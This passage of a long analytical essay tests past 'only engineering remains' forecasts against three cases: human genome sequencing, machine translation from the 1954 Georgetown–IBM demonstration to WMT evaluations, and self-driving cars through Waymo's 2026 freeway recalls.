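The formula assumes that reads fall evenly across the genome and that the computer recognizes every true overlap and no false ones. Repeated sequence, which makes up about half of the human genome, breaks the second assumption. Suppose the same 1,500-letter passage occurs twice, once between regions A and B and once between C and D. A 500-letter read from inside the passage fits both places, and no read spans the whole passage, so the computer can't determine whether A leads to B or to D. If hundreds of copies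 lie in a row, it may merge their reads into a single copy. More reads of the same length don't help, because they are also too short to cross the repeat.

### Weber and Myers against Green

The public project, which began in 1990, reduced this problem by dividing the genome before sequencing it. Its laboratories grew pieces of about 130,000 letters in bacteria, mapped each piece to its place on the chromosomes, and shotgun-sequenced the pieces one at a time. Two copies of a repeat were then usually in different pieces.

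In *Human Whole-Genome Shotgun Sequencing*, Weber and Myers (1997) proposed to skip the map and shotgun-sequence the whole genome at once. To deal with repeats, they would read both ends of each fragment, and many fragments would be 5,000 to 20,000 letters long. The two reads lie a roughly known distance apart, so a pair with one read on each side of a repeat shows which regions belong together.

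Weber and Myers tested the idea by simulation. At tenfold coverage with 400-letter reads, the simulation left about 16,000 gaps averaging about 70 letters. The simple formula gives only about 3,400 gaps at this coverage. The simulation left more because it ignored overlaps of fewer than 35 letters and all overlaps inside repeats, so the match with the figure for eightfold coverage is a coincidence. In each of 100 runs on an artificial chromosome of 400 million letters, the pairs linked the contigs into one chain from end to end. Weber and Myers put the cost at $390 million over three years, not counting the work of filling the gaps, compared with $900 million by the end of 2003 for the public method.

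Philip Green of the University of Washington replied in the same issue with *Against a Whole-Genome Shotgun* (1997), pointing out that the simulation had not assembled any sequence. It generated positions for the reads, on the assumption that software would join the overlapping ones correctly. Real repeats are also harder to assemble than the simulated ones. They cluster, and some are tens or hundreds of thousands of letters long with copies more than 99.9 percent identical. Whole-genome shotgun sequencing had worked for bacteria, but they have few repeats and genomes about a thousand times smaller than the human genome.

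Green's best argument was that if a whole-genome shotgun failed, the failure would show up too late to change the plan. Nobody would try the assembly until most of the sequencing was done, whereas a laboratory working clone by clone finds its mistakes within weeks, in a single piece of DNA. A pilot study wouldn't help much, because the difficulties grow with the size of the region. Green also argued that the shotgun would save little money, because mapping and preparing the pieces made up less than a tenth of the cost.

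Both sides planned to use a known method of reading DNA, and they disagreed about how to organize the work on a very large scale. This is the kind of dispute one would expect if only engineering remained.

### The race and the finish

In 1998 the biologist Craig Venter founded a company, Celera, to sequence the genome by whole-genome shotgun within three years, and Myers joined him. Celera relied on new machines from Applied Biosystems that still used Sanger's chemistry but replaced the slab of gel with thin tubes and read colored dyes with a laser. The public laboratories bought the same machines and brought their schedule forward. By 2000 they were reading about 1,000 letters a second, fast enough to cover the genome eight times in nine months.

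Both groups announced drafts at the White House on 26 June 2000 and published them in February 2001. Celera's paper covered the euchromatic portion, as Weitzman (2001) noted in *The Celera paper*. This is the looser DNA that holds most genes, and it excludes the densely packed, repetitive regions. Celera had also added the public project's data to its own, so its draft is weak evidence against Green. The mouse genome is better evidence. In December 2002 the public mouse project published a whole-genome shotgun draft that was better than the first human draft, as Powledge reported in *Shotgun sequencing comes of age*. Laboratory mice are inbred, which removed one complication Green had listed, the differences between two copies of a chromosome. Even so, Green had been too pessimistic about the method overall, though he was right about the worst repeats.

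The public project declared its sequence finished in April 2003, 13 years after it began and two years ahead of its target. It cost about $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars, less than the planned $3 billion. The finished parts were more accurate than the National Research Council had asked for. Its committee would have accepted one error in 1,000 letters, while the project's standard was one in 10,000.

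### The missing 8 percent

The 2003 sequence left out about 8 percent of the genome. Most of the missing DNA lay in long stretches of near-identical repeats, for example at the centromeres, where a chromosome's two copies are joined before a cell divides. Weber and Myers had conceded in 1997 that neither their method nor the public one could assemble such stretches perfectly.

Whether the omission broke a promise depends on the document. The National Research Council had named the complete sequence as the ultimate goal, but the Department of Energy had written from the start that long stretches of repetitive DNA "may not need detailed sequencing".

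The Telomere-to-Telomere consortium published the rest in 2022, adding nearly 200 million letters. It used two methods that read single molecules of DNA. The first detects glowing letters as an enzyme adds them to a strand, and reads the same fragment repeatedly, which gives reads of about 20,000 letters with roughly one error in 1,000. The second pulls a strand through a tiny pore and measures how each group of letters changes an electric current. Its reads can exceed 100,000 letters. Reads this long span many repeats. In the longest rows of repeats, the first method's reads are accurate enough to reveal small differences between neighboring copies, which show where each read belongs.

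The consortium also chose a cell line whose two sets of chromosomes were practically identical, so that the computer never had to separate one parent's version from the other's. These cells had no Y chromosome, so the consortium completed that one from another person's DNA in 2023.

Neither long-read method existed in 1990, although the biologist David Deamer had sketched the pore idea in a notebook in 1989. Both work on a different principle from Sanger's method, which sorts copies by length. By the standard used for the piston engine and the turbojet, the last 8 percent of the genome needed a new method.

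### What a genome costs now

Since 2001, the National Human Genome Research Institute has tracked costs at the sequencing centers it funds. According to DataHub's summary of its figures, *The Evolution of DNA Sequencing Costs*, sequencing a human genome cost more than $95 million in 2001 and $525 in 2022, a fall of about 180,000-fold. If the cost had halved every two years, as the cost of computing power roughly did, a genome would still have cost about $74,000. The institute's data end in May 2022, and manufacturers have since advertised materials for about $100 a genome.

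The steepest fall began in January 2008, when the centers switched from Sanger's method to machines that read millions of short fragments at the same time. The newer figures are for an easier job, however. In NHGRI's calculation, the machines produced reads of only 75 to 150 letters, and the computer placed them by comparing them with the existing human sequence. NHGRI also leaves out the cost of assembling the genome and interpreting it. So $525 was the price of the raw data for one more person's genome and did not include the cost of sequencing the first.

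### The medical promises

President Bill Clinton said at the White House in 2000 that the genome would "revolutionize the diagnosis, prevention, and treatment of most, if not all, human diseases". Francis Collins, who led the public project, expected genetic diagnosis within ten years and treatments perhaps five years after that.

Diagnosis has come closest to the promise. In a pilot for Britain's 100,000 Genomes Project, sequencing found the cause of illness in about a quarter of patients with rare diseases, many of whom had already had years of other tests. Sequencing has also led to some treatments. In 2002 British researchers searching tumors for mutations found one in the gene BRAF that is common in melanoma, a skin cancer, and a drug targeting it reached American patients in 2011.

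Sickle cell anemia shows why progress was slower elsewhere. Vernon Ingram found the fault in patients' hemoglobin in the 1950s, decades before anyone sequenced the human genome, but knowing the cause didn't give doctors a cure. Around 2008, researchers who compared many people's genomes found that another gene, BCL11A, helps switch off the healthy hemoglobin made before birth. A treatment that edits this gene's controls won approval in late 2023. It required not just the genome but also CRISPR gene editing, which biologists developed in 2012.

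The Department of Energy had listed heart disease, diabetes and schizophrenia among the disorders its project would help to attack. Researchers have since found hundreds of genetic variants for these disorders, but most change a person's risk only slightly. Clinton's prediction about "most, if not all" diseases is still far from true.

The scientists who planned the project were more cautious than the politicians who celebrated it. The National Research Council expected the function of most genes to remain unknown for many decades after the sequence was complete. It thought there might be 100,000 genes, about five times the number of protein-coding genes that biologists now count.

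### How the verdict depends on the aim

The table shows how three versions of the project's goal fare on the tests of new science, time and aim. The plan was for 15 years from 1990, and a period twice as long ended in 2020.

| Aim | No new science | On time | Same aim | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the sequence, apart from long repeats | Passes | Passes | Passes | Held |
| Read all of it | Fails | Fails | Passes | Held in part |
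| Understand it | Too early | No date | Too early | Undecided |

The first version is the fairest to count, because the Department of Energy made its exception for repeats three years before the work began. A judge who holds the planners to the word "complete" would choose the second. One who looks only at the 2003 sequence would also say "held in part", because it met the tests for method and time but fell short of the aim.

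The cloning of 130,000-letter pieces of human DNA, which biologists developed in 1992, seems more like an improvement of a known method than a new one. It still used bacteria to copy the DNA, and the National Research Council had said that the project would need better ways to clone large fragments.

The third version was never a claim that only engineering remained. The Department of Energy called understanding the genome its ultimate goal but "a very long-range task", and neither planning committee thought faster machines alone would achieve it.

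## Machine translation: from the 1954 demonstration to today's systems

The people who promised machine translation in 1954 had a program that could handle only about sixty Russian sentences, all picked by its designers, whereas the genome planners started with a method that had already sequenced whole viral genomes. Machine translation did eventually work well, but decades late and by methods that nobody had in 1954.

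### The Georgetown–IBM demonstration

On 7 January 1954, at IBM's headquarters in New York, an operator who knew no Russian punched Russian sentences onto cards. An IBM 701 computer printed each one in English a few seconds later. Leon Dostert, a linguist at Georgetown University, had organized the experiment with IBM. The dictionary held 250 words and the program used six rules, according to IBM's press release, *701 Translator* (1954).

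Each dictionary entry was a word, a stem or an ending, with one or two English equivalents and some code numbers. The rules used these codes, not parts of speech such as nouns and verbs. A code on one entry made the program look for another code on a neighboring entry. Depending on what it found, the program chose which equivalent to print and whether to change the word order. The table follows an example that Hutchins's *The first public demonstration of machine translation* works through from the original codes.

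| Russian entry | English choices | What the program did | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| vyelyichyina | magnitude | Copied the only choice | magnitude |
| ugl- | coal / angle | Found a code on the next entry that selects the second choice | angle |
| -a | of / nothing | Found no code before it that cancels "of", so put "of" in front | of angle |
| opryedyelyayetsya | is determined | Copied the only choice | is determined |
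| otnoshyenyi- | relation / the relation | Found a code in the next word that selects the second choice | the relation |
| -yem | by / nothing | Found no canceling code, so put "by" in front | by the relation |
| dlyin- and -i | length, of / nothing | Did the same with "of" | of length |
| dug- and -yi | arc, of / nothing | Did the same with "of" | of arc |
| k | to / for | Found a code on the next entry that selects the first choice | to |
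| radyius- | radius | Copied the only choice | radius |
| -u | to / nothing | Found the canceling code on "k", so printed nothing | |

The result was "Magnitude of angle is determined by the relation of length of arc to radius". The translation used four of the six rules. Of the other two, one reversed a pair of words and the other chose a word's meaning based on the word before it.

The designers had fitted many of the codes to the chosen sentences. For example, the Russian verb *yavlyayetsya* can mean "appears" or "constitutes", and the program chose between them using a code on the preceding word. The entry for "Vladimir" carried the code for "appears", because the only sentence that used this verb about Vladimir said he turned up late for work. The program would have mistranslated a sentence calling Vladimir the director, which uses the same verb. The sample also had no questions, no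 negatives and no subordinate clauses. Hutchins thinks the program could have translated more chemistry sentences built on the same few patterns, but could not have been extended to general text.

Dostert was fairly open about how small the experiment was. He called it "a Kitty Hawk of electronic translation" and said that nobody could yet put a Russian book in at one end and take an English one out at the other. But he also said that his team considered the feasibility of electronic translation "definitely established". He forecast that electronic translation "in important functional areas of several languages" might well be "an accomplished fact" in "five, perhaps three years". He thought scientific and technical literature might need as many as a hundred rules. Plumb (1954) reported in the New York Times that IBM's Cuthbert Hurd expected to have a special translating machine ready in the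 same three to five years. Neither man used the words "only engineering remains", but going from six rules to a hundred on a better machine is an engineering program, so it's fair to count the forecast as an engineering-only claim.

The demonstration led the CIA, acting through the National Science Foundation, to give Georgetown about $400,000 over three years and later nearly $1.5 million. The enlarged team studied the 1954 coding for a few months and then abandoned it.

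### "The box was in the pen"

The Israeli logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel had more reason than most to want machine translation to work, since in 1951 MIT had made him the first person with a job in the field. His 1959 *Report on the State of Machine Translation*, written for the US Navy's research office, called fully automatic translation of high quality an unreasonable aim. *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (Bar-Hillel, 1960) rested its case on a short story about a boy named John, who is delighted to find his lost toy box. The story says "The box was in the pen," and a translator has to know that "pen" here means a playpen and not a writing tool.

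Suppose that "pen" has only two meanings, a writing tool and an enclosure where small children play. Any reader picks the enclosure at once. Bar-Hillel claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" would let a computer do so, and he went through the possible remedies:

- **Grammar** doesn't help, because both meanings are nouns and fit the sentence equally well.
- **A dictionary** lists the two meanings but gives no reason to prefer one here.
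- **Related words nearby** can mislead. A program that takes "inkstand" as a sign of writing would correctly translate "The pen was in the inkstand", and then get "The inkstand was in the pen" wrong.
- **More context** was the remedy of Warren Weaver, the American mathematician whose 1949 memorandum had launched the field. Weaver argued that with enough words on either side, the meaning of the middle word becomes certain. Bar-Hillel replied that this is true only of an intelligent reader.

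The reader relies on knowing that toy boxes are bigger than writing pens and smaller than playpens, which is nowhere in the text. Bar-Hillel's colleagues usually answered that somebody could give the machine such knowledge. He called this "utterly chimerical", because it would take a universal encyclopedia, and even that would not be enough. A person who knows that a room holds exactly eight chairs also knows that it holds more than five, fewer than nine, and so on without end. People infer such facts when they need them, and nobody had a serious proposal for making a machine do the same.

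He conceded that such sentences might be rare in scientific papers, but he worried that researchers misjudged what remained. If a program cuts the possible readings of a twenty-word Russian sentence from tens of thousands to about eighty, the work looks nearly finished, but that still leaves four words with three possible meanings each (3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81), and those are the hard words. He expected the last 20 percent of the work to take many times the effort of the first 80. He advised researchers to stop waiting for full automation and build systems in which a person corrects the machine's output.

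### What ALPAC measured

In 1964 the agencies funding the research had the National Academy of Sciences set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) under John Pierce of Bell Laboratories. *Language and Machines* (1966), the committee's report, found that no machine had translated general scientific text without human help and that none was about to. In 1962, after eight years of work, the Georgetown project still needed human editors to produce a useful translation, and the edited version took slightly longer and cost more than human translation.

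The best measurements came from a study that gave readers a comprehension test to compare two machine versions of the same Russian documents in English with a human translation.

| Text | Accuracy | Reading speed | Comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics, raw machine output | 10% lower | 21% slower | 29% lower |
| Physics, edited by a person | 3% lower | 11% slower | 13% lower |
| Earth sciences, raw machine output | 16% lower | 21% slower | 25% lower |
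| Earth sciences, edited by a person | 5% lower | 11% slower | 23% lower |

Readers could learn a good deal from raw output, though it was unpleasant to read. In an article on space biology, a descendant of the Georgetown system turned guinea pigs into "maritime piglets", and the US Air Force's system turned cells of different tissues into "cages of different fabrics". ALPAC printed these samples beside sentences from the 1954 program, which read much better. The comparison was unfair to the later systems, because their designers had not chosen the text to be translated.

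The committee also argued that the United States had no shortage of translators, so even a working machine would have met little need. That argument was about demand and doesn't show whether the science was ready. Victor Yngve of MIT told the committee that fully automatic translation would come some day, but that it required "considerable basic knowledge" that "we simply don't have at the moment". The risk was therefore still scientific twelve years after Dostert had called feasibility established.

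Many projects lost their funding after the report, though some American groups carried on, as the translation company Pangeanic notes in its history of the episode. The committee had wanted the funding redirected rather than cut, and Pierce recommended $2.5 to $3 million a year for basic research on language with computers.

### Learning from translated text

Peter Brown, Robert Mercer and their colleagues at IBM took a different approach in *A Statistical Approach to Machine Translation* (1990). They wrote no rules of grammar. To translate a French sentence *f*, their program searched for the English sentence *e* with the highest value of

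P(e) × P(f | e)

The first term is the probability that somebody would write *e* in English, which the program estimated from counts of word sequences. The second is the probability that *e* would be translated into French as *f*, which the program estimated from the English and French versions of the Canadian parliament's proceedings.

Those records pair up sentences but not words, so the program had to work out which word matches which. Suppose the whole record is "the house" with "la maison" and "the flower" with "la fleur". At first the program treats every word pairing within a sentence pair as equally likely. But "the" occurs with "la" twice and with "maison" and "fleur" only once each, so a first count gives 50 percent for "la" as the translation of "the" and 25 percent for each of the others. The program then counts again using these estimates. Because "maison" now matches "house"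 better than "the", the program credits less of it to "the", and the figures become 60, 20 and 20 percent. Further rounds bring "la" closer to 100 percent.

In a first test of statistical translation, on 73 French sentences with a small vocabulary, about half of the translations were acceptable. This was unimpressive, but the method improved with more text, whereas older systems improved only when linguists wrote more rules. Google's public translation service used statistical models for about ten years.

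This counts as new science because the method was new by any reasonable standard, though the general idea was older than Dostert's forecast. Weaver had proposed in 1949 that translation might resemble code-breaking, and Bar-Hillel had complained of an "overestimation of statistics" in *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages*. But nobody in 1954 knew how to estimate the probabilities, and a program that learns from examples works on a different principle from one that follows hand-written codes.

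Neural networks changed the method again. A network represents words as lists of numbers and adjusts its internal weights until its output matches the translations it is learning from. The systems that researchers at Google and in Montreal built in 2014 squeezed the whole source sentence into one list of numbers before writing the translation, and they tended to lose the details of long sentences. Later that year Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio introduced attention to deal with this. Before writing each word, the network gives every source word *i* a relevance score *sᵢ* and converts the scores into weights that add up to one:

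weightᵢ = e^(sᵢ) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + … + e^(sₙ))

If three words score 2, 0 and 0, the first gets 79 percent of the weight and the others about 11 percent each. The network then uses the weighted average, so it can draw on whichever part of the sentence matters.

In *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), Ashish Vaswani and colleagues at Google introduced the transformer, a network that relates every word in a text to every other word. The numbers that represent "pen" can depend on "toy" and "box" several sentences back. Transformers also process all the words of a training text at once, which made it practical to train them on far more text. Large language models use the same design.

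None of this supplied the basic knowledge of language that Yngve thought was missing. Linguists still have no complete account of how people determine meaning. The new methods let engineers build translation systems without one, because the networks learn from examples.

### Microsoft's claim of human parity

In March 2018 Hany Hassan and colleagues at Microsoft published *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation*. They defined parity as no statistically significant difference between the scores people give to human and machine translations. Their test set was about 2,000 sentences from news stories. Bilingual crowd workers saw one sentence at a time with a translation and rated the translation from 0 to 100. The best Microsoft system and a translation by hired professionals both averaged about 69.

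Two groups re-examined the published translations within months. In one group, Samuel Läubli, Rico Sennrich and Martin Volk had professional translators compare the human and machine versions. When judging the accuracy of single sentences, the translators preferred the machine version in 50 percent of cases and the human version in 41 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. When judging the accuracy of whole articles, they preferred the human version by 52 percent to 37. For fluency, they preferred the human version in both cases. Many errors can't be seen in a single sentence. In one article, for example, the machine gave the same WeChat service several English names, one of which attributed it to Twitter.

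Antonio Toral and colleagues also found that about half of the "Chinese" test sentences were originally written in English and had been translated into Chinese for the test. Translated text tends to be simpler, which makes it easier to translate back into English. On sentences first written in Chinese, the human translation was significantly better than the machine's. Professional translators saw a wider gap between human and machine translation than non-professionals did.

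Hassan and colleagues had met their own definition of parity, and they had not claimed parity for other languages or kinds of text. But their system did not translate whole news articles as well as a person, which is what anyone would assume from the claim.

### The 2025 and 2026 evaluations

The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs the main yearly comparison of translation systems. Its 2025 round avoided all three weaknesses of the Microsoft test: the texts were originals in the source language, the systems received whole documents, and professional annotators judged the translations. The organizers also deliberately chose difficult texts. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that the human translations reached the top group in only six of 15 language pairs. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general language model,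 beat the other models in 14.

This is much better evidence than the 2018 test, though better human translators than those the organizers hired might have scored higher. The systems still had trouble with unusual input, specialist terms and grammatical gender. Speech was the hardest to translate, probably because automatic transcription had introduced errors, and literary texts were the easiest.

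The organizers made the test harder again in 2026. *North Small Translate* (2026), a paper from the AI company Cohere, describes an older WMT test as mostly "solved" by the best systems and significantly easier than the new one. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) reports an automatic ranking of the 2026 entries, in which human translation from scratch came in the middle, with an average rank of 13.3. Machine output corrected by a person, the partnership that Bar-Hillel had recommended in 1960, came first, at 1.3. Automatic rankings deserve some suspicion, since the system that led nearly all of them in 2025 did considerably worse with human judges.

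Results are weaker for languages with less text to learn from. *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the translations human judges rated best in 2025 averaged 98.9 out of 100 for English into simplified Chinese, but 88.9 into Estonian and 83.4 into Icelandic. For the 2026 texts, Kanojia and colleagues had seven models produce candidate translations and used automatic quality scores to choose among them. Of the 198 documents chosen for Belarusian, 63 were in another language, mostly Ukrainian. For Kazakh the number was 54, nearly all Russian. The scoring programs gave higher scores to fluent text in a bigger language than to a correct translation in a smaller one. A penalty for the wrong language solved the problem, but developers who tune their systems on such scores could easily miss the error.

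Some teams have gone back to older tools for the smallest languages. The *WMT26* conference program on Machine Translate includes a system for Northern Sámi and English built from dictionaries and translation rules, and another that gives a language model explicit grammatical knowledge.

### Whether Bar-Hillel was right

Bar-Hillel's sentence is no longer a useful test. Textbooks have discussed it for decades, so the answer is probably in language models' training data. The WMT results are better evidence because the organizers look for recent texts. Machines outscored professional translators on difficult documents in most of the language pairs, which they could hardly have done without using knowledge of the world to settle meanings.

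Bar-Hillel was right that good translation needs knowledge of the world and that the methods of 1960 could not provide it, but wrong that no imaginable program could. He assumed that somebody would have to write down the facts and a scheme for drawing inferences from them, whereas a trained network learns both, imperfectly, from text. In 1962 he went further and wrote that the quality of unaided machine translation "will never approach that of qualified human translators". That has turned out to be false for widely used languages. It is still partly true for Icelandic and Kazakh, although the reason is a shortage of text to learn from.

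The table shows how both claims score on the tests of new science, time and aim. Dostert's five years ended in 1959, and a period twice as long would have ended in 1964.

| Claim | No new science | On time | Same aim | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dostert, 1954: translation in important areas of several languages within five years | Fails | Fails | Passes | Held in part |
| Microsoft, 2018: human parity in Chinese-to-English news | Does not apply | Does not apply | Fails | Failed |

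The verdict "held in part" is generous to Dostert. He passes one of the three tests because machines now do what he described, and more, but anyone who had funded his program because of his forecast would have got almost none of what he predicted. A judge in 1964 would have failed him on all three. The Microsoft claim accompanied a result, so the only test is whether it achieved its aim, and a judge who accepted the paper's definition of parity would pass it.

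## Self-driving cars: why rare situations took longer than the first 98 percent

The program IBM demonstrated in 1954 could translate only sentences its designers had chosen. The builders of self-driving cars gave a more convincing demonstration on public highways. In July 1995 Dean Pomerleau and Todd Jochem, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, crossed the United States in a Pontiac minivan. According to Automotive IQ's *Top Five*, a computer steered it for 2,797 of the 2,849 miles, or 98 percent. Another 25 years passed before the public could hail a car with nobody at the wheel, and in late 2026 such cars still work only in certain places.

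### From the 1995 drive to the Urban Challenge

The minivan's program only found the road ahead in video images and worked out which way to turn the wheel. Carnegie Mellon University's *Navlab 5* notes that the researchers handled the throttle and brake themselves. The 98 percent therefore covers only steering, mostly on highways, where steering is easiest. Pomerleau was fairly cautious about what the figure meant. Twenty years later, he recalled in a Carnegie Mellon University article (2015) that his group had expected fully autonomous driving to be "10-20 years out".

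The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, then organized races for driverless vehicles. In 2004 the best entry covered about seven miles of a 142-mile desert course. Five vehicles finished a similar course the next year. For the Urban Challenge, in November 2007, DARPA laid out streets on a disused air base in California. The cars had to merge, park and take turns at intersections among other robots and cars with human drivers. Six of the eleven finalists completed the course, and Carnegie Mellon's car won at an average of about 14 miles per hour. The course had no pedestrians, cyclists or traffic lights, but the cars were working prototypes in a simplified town, which is further along than a laboratory demonstration. Google hired several of the leading engineers and started its own project in 2009.

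### What Brin and Musk promised

On 25 September 2012, California's governor signed a law at Google's offices to allow tests of self-driving cars. Google co-founder Sergey Brin said "you can count on one hand the number of years" until people could try the technology, the Mountain View Voice (2012) reported. He expected many Google employees to test the cars within a year and the public to get them "several years after that". Brin gave a timeline, but he didn't specify which roads the cars would drive on or say that the science was finished.

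Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, came much closer to saying that only engineering remained. In March 2015 he told a conference, "I view it as a solved problem", according to Fortune (2015), and compared cars to elevators, which once needed operators. That December he told Fortune that "we have all the pieces, and it's just about refining those pieces". He estimated that a car able to drive on any road in any condition would take two years. Electrek (2015) quotes him as saying that the car must perform the whole trip with a lower chance of an accident than a person has.

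Musk repeated the claim in June 2016, calling autonomous driving "basically a solved problem". He made an exception for city driving at 30 to 40 miles per hour, which he called "a little dodgy", according to CDRinfo's *Tesla's Musk Talks About Robot Cars, People on Mars* (2016). In remarks reprinted by UNIAN, he said complete autonomy was less than two years away, but that regulators would take at least another year because they would want billions of miles of data.

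### Why 98 percent means so little

American drivers have about 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, or one every 526,000 miles. Pomerleau and Jochem had to steer their self-driving car for about one mile in 55. Few of those miles would have ended in a crash, but the car needed help nearly 10,000 times as often as American drivers have a reported crash. Most miles are easy, so the high percentage that the car steered itself mainly reflects how common easy miles are.

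Rare situations are also slow to find. Suppose there are a thousand kinds of rare situation, such as a mattress in the road or a police officer waving traffic through a red light, and each kind turns up once in a million miles on average. A car would meet one of them about every thousand miles, so engineers can't ignore them, but fixing one kind removes only a thousandth of the problem. The chance that a given kind has not appeared after *m* million miles of testing is about e^(−m), the same formula that gives the fraction of a genome missed by shotgun sequencing. After a million miles, about 370 of the thousand kinds are still unseen, and after three million, about 50. In reality some kinds are much rarer than others, which makes the problem worse, because the rarest keep appearing for the first time long after engineers have fixed the common ones.

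### How many miles would prove a car safe

In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a study for the research organization RAND, calculated how far a car would have to drive to show that it is as safe as a person. Americans had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. If a car has the same death rate, its chance of getting through any one mile without a death is

R = 1 − 0.0000000109

and its chance of getting through *n* miles is Rⁿ. To be 95 percent confident that the car is no worse, a tester needs a death-free run so long that a car with the human death rate would manage it only 5 percent of the time:

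Rⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05)/ln(R) ≈ 2.996/0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover these 275 million miles. Google's cars drove 1.3 million miles between 2009 and 2015. Even 275 million miles is enough only if nobody dies. With one death, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles, and with two, to about 580 million.

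Showing that a car is safer than human drivers takes much longer. Kalra and Paddock found that if the car's true death rate is 20 percent lower, testers need about 11 billion miles to have an 80 percent chance of showing it. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that RAND and others used a normal distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. That criticism is fair for the estimates in billions of miles, but not for the 275 million, which comes from the exact formula above. The fleet size of 100 cars is also arbitrary. A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion among safety engineers, calculated that 100,000 cars driving an hour a day on 250 days a year would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years.

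Injuries and crashes are common enough to measure sooner than deaths. A car needs 3.9 million injury-free miles to show that it matches the human rate of reported injuries. But nobody in 2016 could have known whether a self-driving car was less likely than a human driver to kill someone, so anyone who called the problem solved was guessing about deaths, which matter most.

### What changed between 2016 and 2026

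In 2016 neural networks could already recognize cars and pedestrians in camera images, but separate programs usually handled data from radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Newer networks combine data from all the sensors into one picture of the surroundings. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, used this progress partly to save money by reducing the number of cameras from 29 in its fifth-generation system to 13 in its sixth.

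To predict how other road users would move, older programs relied heavily on hand-written rules and on extending each user's current path. Networks trained on recorded traffic now propose several possible paths for each user, with probabilities. *MotionLM*, a model published by Waymo researchers in 2023, predicts the movements of several road users together, step by step, much as a language model predicts words.

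**Simulation.** Recordings of good driving contain few mistakes, so a network trained only on them has few examples of how to recover from one. In *ChauffeurNet* (2018), three Waymo researchers trained a network on 30 million examples, about 60 days of continuous driving, and found that imitation alone was not enough. The network drove better after they added artificial examples in which the car had drifted off course or hit something. In February 2026, Waymo described a simulator that generates camera and lidar data for scenes its cars have never recorded.

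Waymo's cars compare what their sensors detect with a detailed map made beforehand that shows the locations of lanes, curbs and signals. The cars also share changes with one another. This method works well in ordinary conditions, but road closures cause problems.

In an unclear situation, a self-driving car can request remote assistance from a person in an office, who might tell it whether it may go around a blocked lane but generally doesn't steer. Kyle Vogt, who ran Waymo's rival Cruise, wrote in November 2023 that its cars were getting such help 2 to 4 percent of the time. That is close to the share of the 1995 trip that needed human steering, though Cruise's cars had the far harder task of driving on San Francisco's streets.

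### New methods or refinement

The case for refinement is that the basic design has not changed. The leading cars of 2007 also sensed their surroundings, located themselves on a map, predicted what other cars would do and planned a path. Learning to drive from examples goes back to at least 1989, when Carnegie Mellon road-tested a neural network that steered a converted army ambulance, as Roos recounts in a history of driverless cars. On this view, the later networks improved parts of an existing design.

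However, much of what makes today's self-driving cars work did not exist when Brin spoke. Within weeks of his forecast, a neural network won the main image-recognition contest by a wide margin, which led most of the field to adopt such networks. The transformer followed in 2017. Self-driving engineers also replaced many of their hand-written rules for predicting traffic with learning from examples, a change that counts as a new method in machine translation.

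The view that only engineering remained is only slightly stronger for cars in mapped cities. By 1989 researchers had an experimental car with a working program that learned from examples, which machine translation researchers lacked in 1954, and Waymo kept its overall design while improving the parts. The view that new ideas were needed looks better for cars meant to drive anywhere without detailed maps. In 2024, eight years after Musk called the problem basically solved, Tesla replaced most of its hand-written driving rules with a network trained on video.

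### Cruise and the closed freeway lanes

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of an empty Cruise self-driving car. The car braked but hit her too, stopped, and then pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet. Exponent, an engineering firm that investigated for Cruise, found that the software had mistaken the impact for a side collision. Moving out of traffic is sensible after a minor side collision, but here it made the woman's injuries worse. California suspended Cruise's permits three weeks later, partly because regulators believed the company had withheld the part of the video that showed the dragging. General Motors, which owned Cruise, stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

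Waymo's trouble on freeways began on 18 May 2026, when its cars drove into active construction zones. The company stopped its freeway rides, recalled the cars and updated the software to handle road closures better. In late July its cars were about to return to the Bay Area's freeways (Barmann, 2026, *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*). In November three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, and another seemed to try to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. California barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling the operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" (KQED, *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations*). Waymo then stopped freeway rides in all five areas where it had offered them (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations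 of its self-driving cars*).

Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed lanes, but its first repair had failed, and it was still working on another when it issued a new recall on 19 November. The recall covered 4,488 cars, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). A second recall concerned police hand signals. A Waymo car had followed an officer's directions, then had a collision after something blocked the officer from view.

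Waymo's cars have had similar trouble with school buses. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that federal investigators are examining why the cars kept passing stopped school buses with flashing red lights. Most of the violations happened after Waymo sent out a software update to prevent them. Closed lanes and school buses aren't especially rare. A programmer can write the rule for either in a sentence, but the car must also recognize every arrangement of cones, trucks and lights to which the rule applies.

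### Waymo's safety record

Waymo's weekly rides rose from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. Fortune put the figure at more than half a million in November 2026. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the company serves 15 metropolitan areas.

The largest safety analysis is Waymo's own. It covers more than 270 million miles driven with nobody at the wheel through June 2026 in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares its number of crashes, regardless of fault, with an estimate of the number human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

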